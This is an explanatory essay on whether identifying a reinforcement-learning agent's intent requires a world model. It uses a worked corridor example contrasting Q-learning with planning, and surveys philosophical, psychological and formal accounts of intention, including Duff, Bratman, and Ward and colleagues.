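# Whether identifying an agent's intent requires a model of its world: model-free and model-based agents compared

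## Policies, models and intent: the terms of the question

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. A model-based agent predicts what each available action would lead to and chooses by comparing the predictions. A model-free agent makes no such explicit predictions and acts on habits or scores learned from past rewards. This difference matters for intent because to intend something is, roughly, to act in order to bring it about, and it is not obvious that a system can do that without predicting the results of its actions. It is also not obvious how anyone else could tell what such a system was trying to achieve.

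Intent separates murder from accidental killing. Ashton and Franklin argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2022) that it also determines whether some acts are wrong at all. Deception usually requires intending another person to believe a falsehood, and competition law often forbids conduct intended to drive rivals out of business. Enforcing such laws when an algorithm commits the act requires establishing what the algorithm intended.

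### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state and takes one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a next state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in each state. A world model, or transition model, instead predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. The notation p(s′ | s, a) stands for the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s.

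Later rewards count for less than earlier ones because a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. A reward three steps away is therefore multiplied by γ³. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the total reward finite when an agent goes on acting forever, and it favours quick routes over slow ones. He also offers a more intuitive interpretation, in which the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

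The value function, Q, ties these pieces together. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy an equation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here an action's value is its immediate reward, R(s, a), plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available in the next state, where E averages over the possible next states. An agent with the right values acts optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

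### A corridor with two buttons

A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, illustrates all these ideas. Button A moves the agent one cell to the right and button B moves it one cell to the left, except that B does nothing in cell 1. Reaching cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Working backwards from the exit gives the values. Pressing A in cell 4 gives a reward of 1 immediately, so it is worth 1. Pressing A in cell 3 gives no reward but moves the agent to cell 4, where the best action is worth 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. By the same calculation, A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 in cell 1. Pressing B only delays the reward, because the agent can always turn round. In cell 4, B moves the agent to cell 3, where the best action is worth 0.9, so B is worth 0.9 × 0.9 =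 0.81. In cells 1 and 2, B leaves the agent in cell 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561 in both.

| Cell | A leads to | A is worth | B leads to | B is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.729 | 1 | 0.6561 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.6561 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 5 (exit) | 1 | 3 | 0.81 |

A is the better button in every cell, but this result depends on the discount. With γ = 1, every entry in the two "worth" columns would be 1, because the agent eventually reaches the exit whatever it presses first, and the scores would not help it choose. With γ = 0, only A in cell 4 would have any value. Murphy makes the same comparison on a slightly shorter line of cells.

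### A learner without a map and a planner with one

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in his 1989 thesis, is the standard example of a model-free method. The agent keeps a table with one score for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old score. The new estimate is the reward r just received plus the discounted best score in the new state. The step size η sets how much of the difference the agent adds to the old score.

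A Q-learner starts in the corridor with eight zeros and a step size of 1. Its updates leave every entry at zero until it presses A in cell 4, which changes that entry to 1. The next time it presses A in cell 3, the best score in the cell where it lands is 1, so the entry for A in cell 3 becomes 0.9. Later presses of A in cell 2 and then cell 1 set their entries to 0.81 and 0.729, as the effect of the reward spreads back from the exit one cell at a time. The B column fills up only if the agent sometimes presses B, so practitioners usually have it choose at random on a small share of steps. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, proved that such a table converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The step size doesn't need to shrink in a corridor without randomness.

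The update uses the next state s′ only to look up a score, and the agent discards s′ after making the correction. The finished table contains only the two "worth" columns above, so it doesn't record that pressing A in cell 3 leads to cell 4. Some model-free methods keep even less. Policy-gradient methods can adjust the policy directly, without scores, and an agent trained that way might end up with only four entries, each "press A".

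A planner starts from the other two columns, headed "leads to", and the fact that entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1. One way to plan, before pressing any button, is value iteration. The planner gives every cell a value of zero, then sweeps through the cells repeatedly, setting each value to the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next cell. The first sweep gives cell 4 a value of 1, the second gives cell 3 a value of 0.9, and after four sweeps every value is correct. Murphy notes that each sweep cuts the largest remaining error to at most γ times its former size. In the corridor, that error starts at 1 and falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and then 0. The planner can instead search forward from its current cell. From cell 3, it can reach the exit by pressing A twice, or by pressing B once and then A three times. The first route is worth 0.9 and the second 0.729,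 so it presses A.

The Q-learner and the planner therefore press A everywhere, and nobody who merely watched them walk down the corridor could tell them apart.

The distinction between the two is less clear in practice. A planner that computed its scores once, stored them and discarded the map would then look up its actions exactly as the Q-learner does. Ashton and Franklin similarly point out that both kinds of training produce a policy function, and that an agent with a finished policy only looks up what to do. The label "model-based" is best kept for an agent that still uses its model to compare consequences before it chooses. Some designs mix the two approaches, such as Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990), which learned a model from real experience and planned with it while continuing to act.

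### What counts as a world model

The idea of an internal model predates the field. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea from Craik through Dyna to the present. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) starts later, in 2018, with a simulator that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained for an agent to plan in, and describes how the term "world model" then spread to generators of three-dimensional scenes and video.

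Researchers now use the term "world model" for different things. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), NVIDIA means systems that learn an environment's dynamics and generate video of it, while Danijar Hafner and colleagues mean systems that predict, in a compressed internal code, what follows an action. Fei-Fei Li sorts world models into renderers, which produce pixels, simulators, which produce next states, and planners, which propose actions. The Shanghai team objects that a single internal model could produce all three outputs, and ranks understanding the present situation above predicting the next one. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adopts the broadest definition, a learned representation of some aspect of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly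 containing a model.

For questions about intent, the relevant kind of world model predicts what state follows from a given state and action. The prediction may be rough and need not involve pictures, but it must take the action as an input. The broad definition is too generous. The Q-learner's scores rise towards cell 5, so they reflect something of the corridor's layout, and on a loose enough reading the Q-learner would have a world model by definition. A video generator that continues a scene without taking an action as input doesn't qualify either, since nobody could use it to compare A with B. Under the predictive definition, whether a capable policy contains a world model is a question of fact that evidence could settle.

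### Having an intention, identifying it, explaining it

An intended outcome is a state of the world that an agent acts to bring about. In the corridor, the obvious candidate is being in cell 5, and passing through cell 4 is at most a means to that. If the floor of cell 4 squeaked, the squeak would be a side effect, even though every successful walk from the left would produce both the squeak and the reward.

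Does the Q-learner intend to reach cell 5? It learned its habits because reaching cell 5 earned a reward, yet its table has no row for cell 5, because the agent never has to choose anything there. One shortcut is to equate purpose with reward. Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all talk of goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If that is right, anything trained on reward has a goal more or less automatically. Murphy fairly comments that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes", but this leaves the question largely open.

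Whether an observer can identify the intention is a separate question. An observer who knows the corridor and sees four presses of A take the agent from cell 1 to the exit can make a reasonable guess. Seeing only the presses gives almost no grounds for one, because in a corridor with the buttons swapped, the same presses would keep the agent against the wall in cell 1. Even an observer who knows the corridor has to decide whether the agent wants to reach cell 5, to move right or to press A, since all three fit what happened.

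Another question is whether the agent can explain its intention by stating which outcome an action was meant to produce and how. The planner in cell 3 can print its forecast that A leads to cell 4, A again leads to cell 5, and cell 5 gives a reward of 1. The Q-learner can print 0.9 and 0.729. Those numbers show that A ranks above B and by how much, but they do not specify an outcome.

Whether an agent has an intention is a separate question from whether others can identify it or whether the agent can explain it. A chess player who keeps her plan to herself has an intention that her opponent may never identify, and a patient who has lost his speech can intend to stand up without being able to tell anyone. These questions are easy to confuse when the agent is a machine. It takes one argument to get from "the agent cannot predict its effects" to "the agent cannot explain itself", and a further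 argument to get from there to either "it intends nothing" or "nobody can know what it intends".

### Where the model might sit

"Intent requires a model" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose model. The model might be the agent's, as the planner's map is, or an observer's. An engineer with a floor plan of the corridor can use it and the Q-learner's policy to forecast that the agent will go from cell 3 to 4 to 5, even though the agent itself makes no forecast.

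Alternatively, the model might be in the training record. A log could have recorded each of the Q-learner's steps in a line such as "cell 3, A, reward 0, cell 4". Anyone with that log can estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each next state followed each action, though the learner itself kept only the scores. Some model-free systems do store transitions for a while. The deep Q-network, which outplayed humans at various Atari video games, trained on a buffer of past transitions, as Murphy describes, but used them to correct its scores and not to predict what would happen next. If the learner never pressed B in cell 1, the log has no evidence of what B does there. A simulator that generated the training data, if it still exists, has no such gaps. Ashton and Franklin accept either the data or its generator as the model by which to judge a model-free agent's intent.

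The observer's model and the training record can differ. An engineer's floor plan may describe the deployment environment, where the agent works today, while the log describes the training environment, where it formed its habits. If someone rebuilt the corridor after training, the engineer can better predict what the agent will cause by using the floor plan, though the log arguably better explains why the agent presses A.

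Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have defended four main views. The first is that an agent with no model of its own has no intentions, so there is nothing to identify or explain. Ashton and Franklin hold the second view, that a model-free agent has intentions but cannot explain them, and they look to its training environment for the model that an explanation needs. The third is that an observer's model is enough, because having an intention means behaving in a way that the intention best explains. Those who hold the fourth view doubt the distinction between model-free and model-based agents, because they think any sufficiently capable agent already contains a world model, whatever method produced the agent.

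## The view that intent requires a model inside the agent

People who hold that intent needs a model inside the agent start from the link between intending a result and expecting it. A story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why that link matters. Louis wants to kill his uncle and drives off to do it. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted this death and his driving caused it, yet we wouldn't say he intended to kill his uncle by running over that pedestrian, because he wasn't driving that way in the expectation that it would kill his uncle.

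An agent's intent can't be identified from actual results in place of expected ones. Someone who flips the switch of a broken lamp intends to light the room, though the room stays dark. An action also usually has more results than the agent intends, such as the squeak in cell 4 on the way to the exit. If the agent presses A because it expects to reach the exit, that expectation distinguishes the exit from the squeak. If it expects neither, nothing in the agent favours one over the other, and an observer who picks out the exit is relying on something else. This is the strongest argument for the view, because it suggests that an agent with no representation of consequences has no hidden intention to find.

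In a "practical syllogism", an agent that wants y and believes that doing x will cause y does x. According to *The practical other*, a paper on how children come to understand action, many philosophers have treated this as the basic pattern of everyday psychological explanation. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that an animal's behaviour shows what it wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa.

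### Belief and desire in animals

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this pattern into criteria for animal action. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises them. An action meets the belief criterion if the animal shows that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and the desire criterion if the animal shows that it wants the outcome. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson restated the requirement more strictly, calling for experimental evidence that the action rests on the *rational interaction* of the belief and the desire.

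A rat that presses a lever and gets food may press because it represents the fact that pressing brings food, and it wants food. Or it may press out of habit, with the sight of the lever triggering the press because presses in that situation were rewarded before. *The three principles of action* describes this sort of habit as a simple stimulus-response association with no evaluation of consequences. The habit fails the belief criterion because, although food strengthened it in the past, it links only a lever to a movement. It fails the desire criterion because the link contains nothing that the rat's present appetite for food could affect. If the experimenter spoiled the food or disconnected the lever, the stored habit would stay the same until further presses changed it. *Hierarchical Action Control* therefore gives two tests for a goal-directed action: whether it responds to a change in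 what it causes, and whether it responds to a change in the value of what it causes.

A Q-learner stores more than a bare habit, because it has scores, but each score multiplies probability by value and keeps only the total, while the criteria treat the two separately. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, distinguish belief-like representations, which define the most probable states of the world, from desire-like ones, which define the most valuable. With a discount factor of 0.9, a score of 0.9 could stand for a certain reward of 1 one step away, an immediate reward of 0.9, or a one-in-ten chance of an immediate reward of 9. The agent can't revise its view of what the action does while keeping its view of how good the result would be, because it stores neither separately.

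Behaviour can look sensible without resting on any belief, as a pigeon in Heyes and Dickinson's 1995 reply illustrates. The pigeon had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food, and it pecked at the stimulus. The experimenters then put it on an "omission schedule", under which food followed the stimulus only if the pigeon did not peck. The pigeon pecked and lost the food, so the stimulus stopped predicting food and the pecking died away. Food then returned, the stimulus predicted food again, and the pecking resumed. The bird went through two full cycles in forty trials. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal might go on believing that an action brings food if it still got food some of the time. Chicks that kept approaching a food bowl, for example, got food in about 30% of cases. Heyes and Dickinson answered that occasional success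 doesn't explain the cycle. The pigeon started pecking again because it had got food by *not* pecking, which is the reverse of what a bird acting on a belief about pecking and food should do.

Their broader point applies to the corridor. Evolution fits behaviour to an animal's usual surroundings, so behaviour without any belief behind it will look rational there, and only unusual surroundings can distinguish it from behaviour based on belief. Training likewise fits the Q-learner's behaviour to the corridor, so its walk looks just like the planner's.

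Heyes and Dickinson did not treat a single failed test as proof that an animal lacks intentions. Making rats thirsty ought to change how much they want sugar solution, but their lever-pressing changed only if they had previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped that step would have wrongly concluded that the pressing was not intentional. The criteria are therefore practical guides to what evidence should count.

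### Plans and forward search

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a commitment within a larger plan, and that belief and desire alone don't account for it. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Monday has settled the matter and doesn't keep reconsidering it. Her intention gives her further problems to solve, such as how to reach the airport, and rules out options that conflict with it. Her plan can start out sketchy, but she has to fill in the means in time and keep the whole plan consistent with her beliefs.

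Expecting a result is not the same as intending it. Bratman compares two pilots whose bombing raids will kill children. One wants the deaths to terrorise the enemy, and the other wants to destroy a munitions factory next to a school. Both expect the children to die. If someone evacuated the school, only the first pilot would need a new plan.

Bratman's account requires a model because an agent can't work out means without some grasp of what leads to what. It probably also requires more than the corridor planner has, because a planner that searches afresh at every cell and discards the result never commits itself to anything, even if it chooses the same route each time. *For a science of layered mechanisms* omits this extra requirement and treats an intention as a goal that has passed a series of checks, including whether the goal is achievable and whether it will come about without the agent's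 help. That removes Bratman's separate mental state, but the checks consist of beliefs, so the agent still needs some picture of how things will go.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applies the idea of acting for reasons to machines. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he asks why researchers call reinforcement learners "agents" but not systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples labelled with the right answers. Both kinds learn to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which was enough for agency according to the philosopher Fred Dretske. Butlin's answer is that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they help to achieve. A network that learned "press A" by copying labelled examples could make the same presses as the Q-learner without having learned from what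 the presses led to.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for "minimal agency", and that those which use a model to search forward are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The planner uses the fact that A leads to cell 4 when it searches forward from cell 3, so that fact can be its reason for pressing A. The same fact helps to explain how the Q-learner's score rose to 0.9, but the Q-learner doesn't use it when it looks the score up. Butlin distinguishes agents that search from agents that don't, so a planner that has discarded its map belongs with the Q-learner. His position doesn't amount to denying that such agents have intent, so someone who holds the strict view must also claim that intending anything requires acting for reasons.

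Some recent work in active inference takes the view that intent requires a model inside the agent. Active inference is a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing the gap between prediction and experience. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define intentionality as action grounded in beliefs and desires, and rationality as coherent action that follows from a world model. A forum post, *Refinement of active inference agency ontology*, quotes a paper that divides behaviour into reactive, sentient and intentional kinds. It classes model-free reinforcement learning as "reactive" and gives the Q-learning table as an example.

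### Intention as a calculation

Two groups of researchers have written definitions of intent precise enough to apply to a program. Both definitions depend on what the agent would have done if it could have had the result without the action.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with the agent's "epistemic state". This contains the causal models that the agent considers possible, the probability it gives to each, and a utility function that scores how good each complete outcome would be for it. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix how each depends on others. To find out whether the agent did action a in order to affect some set of outcomes O, one first works out the expected utility of a. One then takes an alternative, a′, and works out its expected utility on the assumption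 that O turns out exactly as it would have under a. The agent was out to affect O if some alternative now does at least as well:

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O held at the values that a would give it)

O must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes has the same effect, which excludes side effects. In one of their examples, a man plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with a woman called Sibella, and each death is worth 50 units to him. Leaving aside the risk of jail, if only Rufus were going to die anyway, the man would still plant the bomb, because he would get 100 by planting it and 50 by staying at home. The same is true if only Sibella were going to die anyway. If both were, he would get 100 by staying at home and have no reason to plant the bomb. The smallest set that removes his motive therefore contains both deaths, so he intends to affect both. If only Rufus's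 death had any value for him, the smallest set would contain that death alone, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

A further step identifies which result the agent intended. For example, a surgeon may operate on a patient with lung cancer who then dies. The surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived, but nobody thinks she intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore say that an agent intends the best of the results it considers possible.

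Every expected utility in this procedure comes from the agent's own models, and what the agent intends can depend on which variables those models contain. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five. The agent intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends the death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. But when a doctor honestly expects no harm from a drug because he didn't read the warnings, they judge his blame by the probabilities he should have had.

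Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, repair a fault in this definition. Their example is a recommender program that earns a point whenever a user watches something. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program a high reward that it did nothing to bring about. On the 2018 definition, the program intends only the outcome in which the user falls asleep, because that is the best outcome it considers possible. In Ward and colleagues' first, simpler formulation, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were sure of the money without it, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if Alice's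 car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

Their full definition allows for several outcomes at once and for chance. It also lets an agent intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others, so the recommender can intend the watching it causes without intending the watching that happens during sleep. They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. This gives the right answer about Louis, whose model represents the pedestrian and the uncle as different people.

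### The planner and the Q-learner under the definition

When the planner is in cell 4, A leads to the exit, cell 5, and is worth 1, while B leads back to cell 3 and is worth 0.81. If B were also guaranteed to lead to cell 5, it would be worth 1 too. The planner therefore intends to reach cell 5.

In cell 3, A is worth 0.9 because it leads to cell 4, and B is worth 0.729. If B also led to cell 4, it would be worth 0.9, so the planner intends to enter cell 4 as a means to the exit. If B were guaranteed to set off the squeak but still moved the agent to cell 2, it would still be worth only 0.729, so the definition classes the squeak as a side effect.

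Nobody can do the same calculation with the Q-learner's table. Finding out what B would be worth in cell 4 if it led to cell 5 requires changing where B leads, and the table doesn't record that. Ward and colleagues show that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. The Q-learner's table links a button directly to a number, with nothing in between. At most, one could say that the Q-learner "intends" a high score, which is not really a state of the world.

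An engineer could supply the missing column from a floor plan, and the calculation would then pick out cell 5 for the Q-learner too. But that answer would depend on the engineer's model, and holders of this view will say that it describes what the Q-learner does for the engineer's purposes. If the definition is read as a claim about the agent's beliefs, it can't be applied to the Q-learner at all, so it doesn't show that the Q-learner intends nothing. That conclusion needs the further premise that intentions depend on the agent's own beliefs, which is the point in dispute.

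### A maze-solver with one hand on the wall

AI safety researchers discussed online how closely having a goal is tied to having a model. The discussion began with a post called *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, which used an example from Rohin Shah. One program plays tic-tac-toe by working through possible sequences of moves, and another looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically, but only the first seems driven by a goal. The post described this difference as closely matching the one between model-based and model-free learning, and the one in psychology between goal-directed behaviour and habit.

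Shah, in the comments, agreed that model-based agents are typically goal-directed but argued that agents without models can be too. He gave the example of a program that solves mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall, a rule that always leads to the exit if the maze's walls are all connected. He wrote that the program seems at least somewhat goal-directed, and that it is hard to find a model in it. The post's author replied that a hard-coded rule clearly needs no model, but that a program which *learned* the rule would presumably have derived it from a learned model of mazes. That presumption looks weak, because a model-free learner that sees only whether there is a wall ahead and to its right could learn the same rule from the rewards it earned.

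A defender of the model requirement has a better answer: the wall-follower reaches exits because its programmer knew something about mazes that the wall-follower itself does not. If the exit lies inside a detached block of walls, the wall-follower may circle the outside forever. It will also walk past an open door on its left that leads to the exit.

Shah's other examples are harder to answer this way. He mentioned OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search switched off. These systems choose actions without an explicit forecast, yet they cope with positions that no programmer foresaw. Shah sees habit and goal-directedness as the ends of a smooth spectrum. He also agreed that a model-based agent would be *less* goal-directed if it never updated its model, so having a model doesn't settle how goal-directed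 an agent is. Another commenter thought the inference from "smart agent" to "model-based" confused how a system is described with how it is built, since whether something is an agent depends only on how well that description fits it.

### How much "expects" demands

The argument from expectation depends on what "expects" means. Someone who stumbles at the bottom of the stairs in the dark was expecting another step, even though she had made no prediction about steps. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, describes people who run for a departing bus. They may never have considered whether they were running to reach it in time or to make the driver see them and wait, but their running still has a purpose. If expecting something is only being disposed to act in certain ways, an observer might use a model to describe that disposition even if the agent does not contain one.

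Some psychologists define goal-directed action in a similar way. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* calls the usual split between habits and goal-directed actions too simple, and proposes asking whether an action correlates more strongly with the desired outcome or with the context. For example, if Tom has a beer after work because he wants to get drunk, he will accept a different drink with the same effect.

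Ward and colleagues make the dispositional reading precise with a second definition that leaves out the agent's beliefs. They describe an agent by the policy it would adopt under each possible change to its environment. The agent "behaviourally intends" an outcome if fixing that outcome would lead it to adopt a different policy. They prove that this definition agrees with their original one for an agent that would choose optimally after every change and that prefers one policy to another only when the first earns strictly more. For less capable agents the two definitions can disagree, and Ward and colleagues accept that a very broad range of systems may have intent under the behavioural one.

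Suppose pressing A takes slightly more effort than pressing B, and an engineer rewires cell 4 so that B leads to the exit too. The planner presses B as soon as its map includes the change. A Q-learner whose table is fixed goes on pressing A. Nobody can inform it of the rewiring, because its table stores only scores for actions, not where they lead. The engineer could overwrite the score for B, but then the engineer would have done the predicting. If the Q-learner is still learning, it will eventually switch, after a random press of B turns out well. So whether it has the disposition depends on whether "the agent" means the finished table or the table plus further training.

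Those who require a model can drop the demand that it be explicit and still exclude the Q-learner. Their best reply is that an expectation must be able to guide the choice before the new result occurs, and must be open to correction as an expectation. Hurley (2003), in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons*, sets a similar condition. She argues that animals without full conceptual abilities can have reasons for action tied to particular contexts, but that a reason is the animal's own only if the animal can make mistakes. The woman on the stairs passes this test, since she was wrong about the step and corrected herself at once. A planner with a faulty map can be wrong about where A leads. The Q-learner can have a score that is too high, but it can't be wrong about where A leads, because it has no expectation about that. Without some such limit, the dispositional reading applies to too many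 things. Heyes and Dickinson complained that people could attribute beliefs and desires even to sunflowers turning to the light, and asked for conditions under which such attributions would be inappropriate.

This reply is convincing about tables, but accepting it means giving up the simple claim that no model-free agent has intentions. A large neural network trained without a model might still develop internal states that track what its actions will cause, separately from how good the results are. If those states guide its choices, it meets the weakened requirement. The label "model-free" describes only the training method, so it doesn't rule this out.

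A different objection locates the purpose outside the agent's mind. Butterfill calls its supporters, who include the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Teleologists. When Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up, Mentalists and Teleologists agree that her liking lilies is among his reasons. Mentalists say this is because he acts on the belief that she likes them, while Teleologists say it is because his action normally works only if she does. In Millikan's version, an action's purpose depends on which past successes explain why it is repeated. On this view, the Q-learner in the corridor does have a purpose. Its training history favours the exit over the squeak because only the exit earned rewards.

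Butterfill thinks that each account fits a different kind of purposive action, but he counts learnt responses to stimuli as neither kind and groups them with reflexes. Those who require an internal model can also object to the idea that an agent's history fixes its intentions. A second Q-learner could train in a corridor with no exit, where pressing A in cell 4 rang a bell, earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. It would finish with the same table as the first. If history fixes intentions, the two agents intend different things, although they are now identical inside and would act identically in any corridor. Anyone who thinks that an intention must be part of what moves an agent to act will find that hard to accept.

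## The view that a model-free agent can have intent but cannot explain it

In a paper written in 2022 and posted online in January 2025, Ashton and Franklin treat an agent's training as part of what determines its intent. They hold that a model-free agent can intend an outcome without planning for it, but that explaining its intent requires a model, and explaining it accurately requires the environment in which the agent learned.

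Their case for intent without planning starts from the law. Common-law courts often leave "intent" undefined because they trust jurors to share an ordinary idea of it. The legal definition in their argument mentions wanting a result and believing that an act might bring it about, but not planning. A reinforcement learner has a reward function, which can stand in for wanting. Training makes the learner more likely to repeat actions that brought rewards, which might stand in for believing. A model-free agent can meet the definition if both substitutions work, but most of the problems arise from the substitute for belief.

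### Wanting, believing and acting on the belief

The definition comes from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. In Ashton and Franklin's summary, an agent intends to bring about X if it wants X, believes that its act might bring X about, and acts because of that belief.

An example in Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990) supports the view that an agent can intend an action without planning it. Duff imagines picking up the shopping that an old man next to him has dropped. He means to pick it up, though he isn't aware of deliberating or deciding. To the objection that he must have decided subconsciously, Duff replies that we would infer such a decision only because we already knew he meant to pick up the shopping, so we can't be using the decision to identify his intent.

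To apply the definition, Ashton and Franklin suppose that an agent is rewarded directly for X. If one action brought about X more often than another during training, the agent became more likely to choose it. The trained agent acts on that experience, so arguably it acts on something like a belief, though they add that they may be "stretching belief too far".

That worry is serious because Duff ends up giving belief the main role. People intend many things that they don't want in the ordinary sense, such as a painful operation. We can say that the patient "wants" the operation in a broader sense, but only because we already see that she is acting in order to have it. Duff therefore thinks that wanting adds nothing useful to an account of intention in action. On his account, someone intends a result if she acts as she does because she believes that her action might bring it about. The Q-learner's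 reward function thus supplies the want, which Duff considers unnecessary, but the Q-learner lacks the belief that he requires.

By "because", he also means that the agent would not act this way without the belief, and would switch if it believed that another action would achieve the result much more efficiently. A Q-learner with a fixed table can't switch for that reason, as the case of the rewired button showed.

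Ashton and Franklin then consider Duff's "test of failure", under which an agent intends the effects whose absence would make its action a failure. In one of Duff's cases, Mrs Hyam poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and set fire to the house to frighten her into leaving town. If the house hadn't caught fire, or Mrs Booth hadn't been frightened, the action would have failed. Mrs Hyam foresaw that people might die, but she wouldn't have counted it a failure if everyone had survived, so on this test she did not intend the deaths.

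The test depends on the agent's beliefs, though it doesn't seem to at first. Suppose someone writes to Pat pretending to be a poor widow, and Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The writer got the money without deceiving anyone, so it may seem that she never intended to deceive Pat. Duff answers that when she sent the letter, she believed she had to deceive Pat to get the money. He therefore asks what would count as failure "in her eyes at the time of her action". To apply the test to the Q-learner, someone would have to say what that phrase refers to.

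### Two definitions with a piece missing

Ashton and Franklin also cite two newer definitions, and shorten both in ways that help their case.

One definition of intent comes from *A simple definition of 'intentionally'* (Quillien and German, 2021), which studies how ordinary people use the word. It holds that an agent intended X if its attitude towards X caused X in the way that everyday psychology expects. In everyday psychology, a person's attitudes determine how good each outcome would be, and her beliefs determine how likely each action is to produce it. Together they give each action an expected utility, and she tends to choose an action with a high one.

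A story about a king shows why the addition matters. His advisers put a sensor on his head, learn that he would favour a bridge, and build it without asking him. His wish caused the bridge, but not through any decision of his, so he did not build it intentionally. Quillien and German also infer that an agent must believe its action has some chance of producing X. If it thought the action made no difference to X, how much it cared about X could not affect its choice.

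The Q-learner partly fits this account. Its scores are expected utilities, and it picks the action with the highest score. But it learned those scores directly through trial and error, without combining an attitude with a belief.

In one of their studies, 195 people read 19 short sentences about a woman called Anne, who was sweating in one and stole a pound of peaches in another. Half of them rated how intentional each event was, and the other half rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The two sets of ratings were closely correlated. *Luck and Intentional Action* (Quillien) applies the same idea to lucky successes. When chance settles the outcome, people see the agent's desire as a weak cause and are less willing to call the action intentional. A trained Q-learner reaches the exit reliably, so people might well say that it does so on purpose. They can safely assume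 that Anne has the relevant beliefs, but they may be wrongly assuming the same of the Q-learner.

The other definition is Ashton's own. According to Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own current estimate, its action can foreseeably cause the result.
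- It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it would have judged less likely to cause it.

The 2022 version requires only that the result was the agent's goal, that the agent had a choice, and that its action "foreseeably" caused the result. It no longer specifies who must be able to foresee the result, which in the original is plainly the agent. One of Ashton's examples is a man who plants a bomb on a plane for the insurance money, unaware that a law-enforcement agency has sold him a fake. The real chance of an explosion is zero, but his own estimate is higher, and that estimate determines what he intends. Ward and colleagues say their definition satisfies the same requirement.

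Ashton's requirements for intent include that the agent has a causal model of its own. Ashton also writes in the same paper that model-free methods "implicitly make plans", since expected rewards feed back information about how desirable future states are. This does not seem to meet the requirement, because an expected reward reflects how good the future is but not what it contains.

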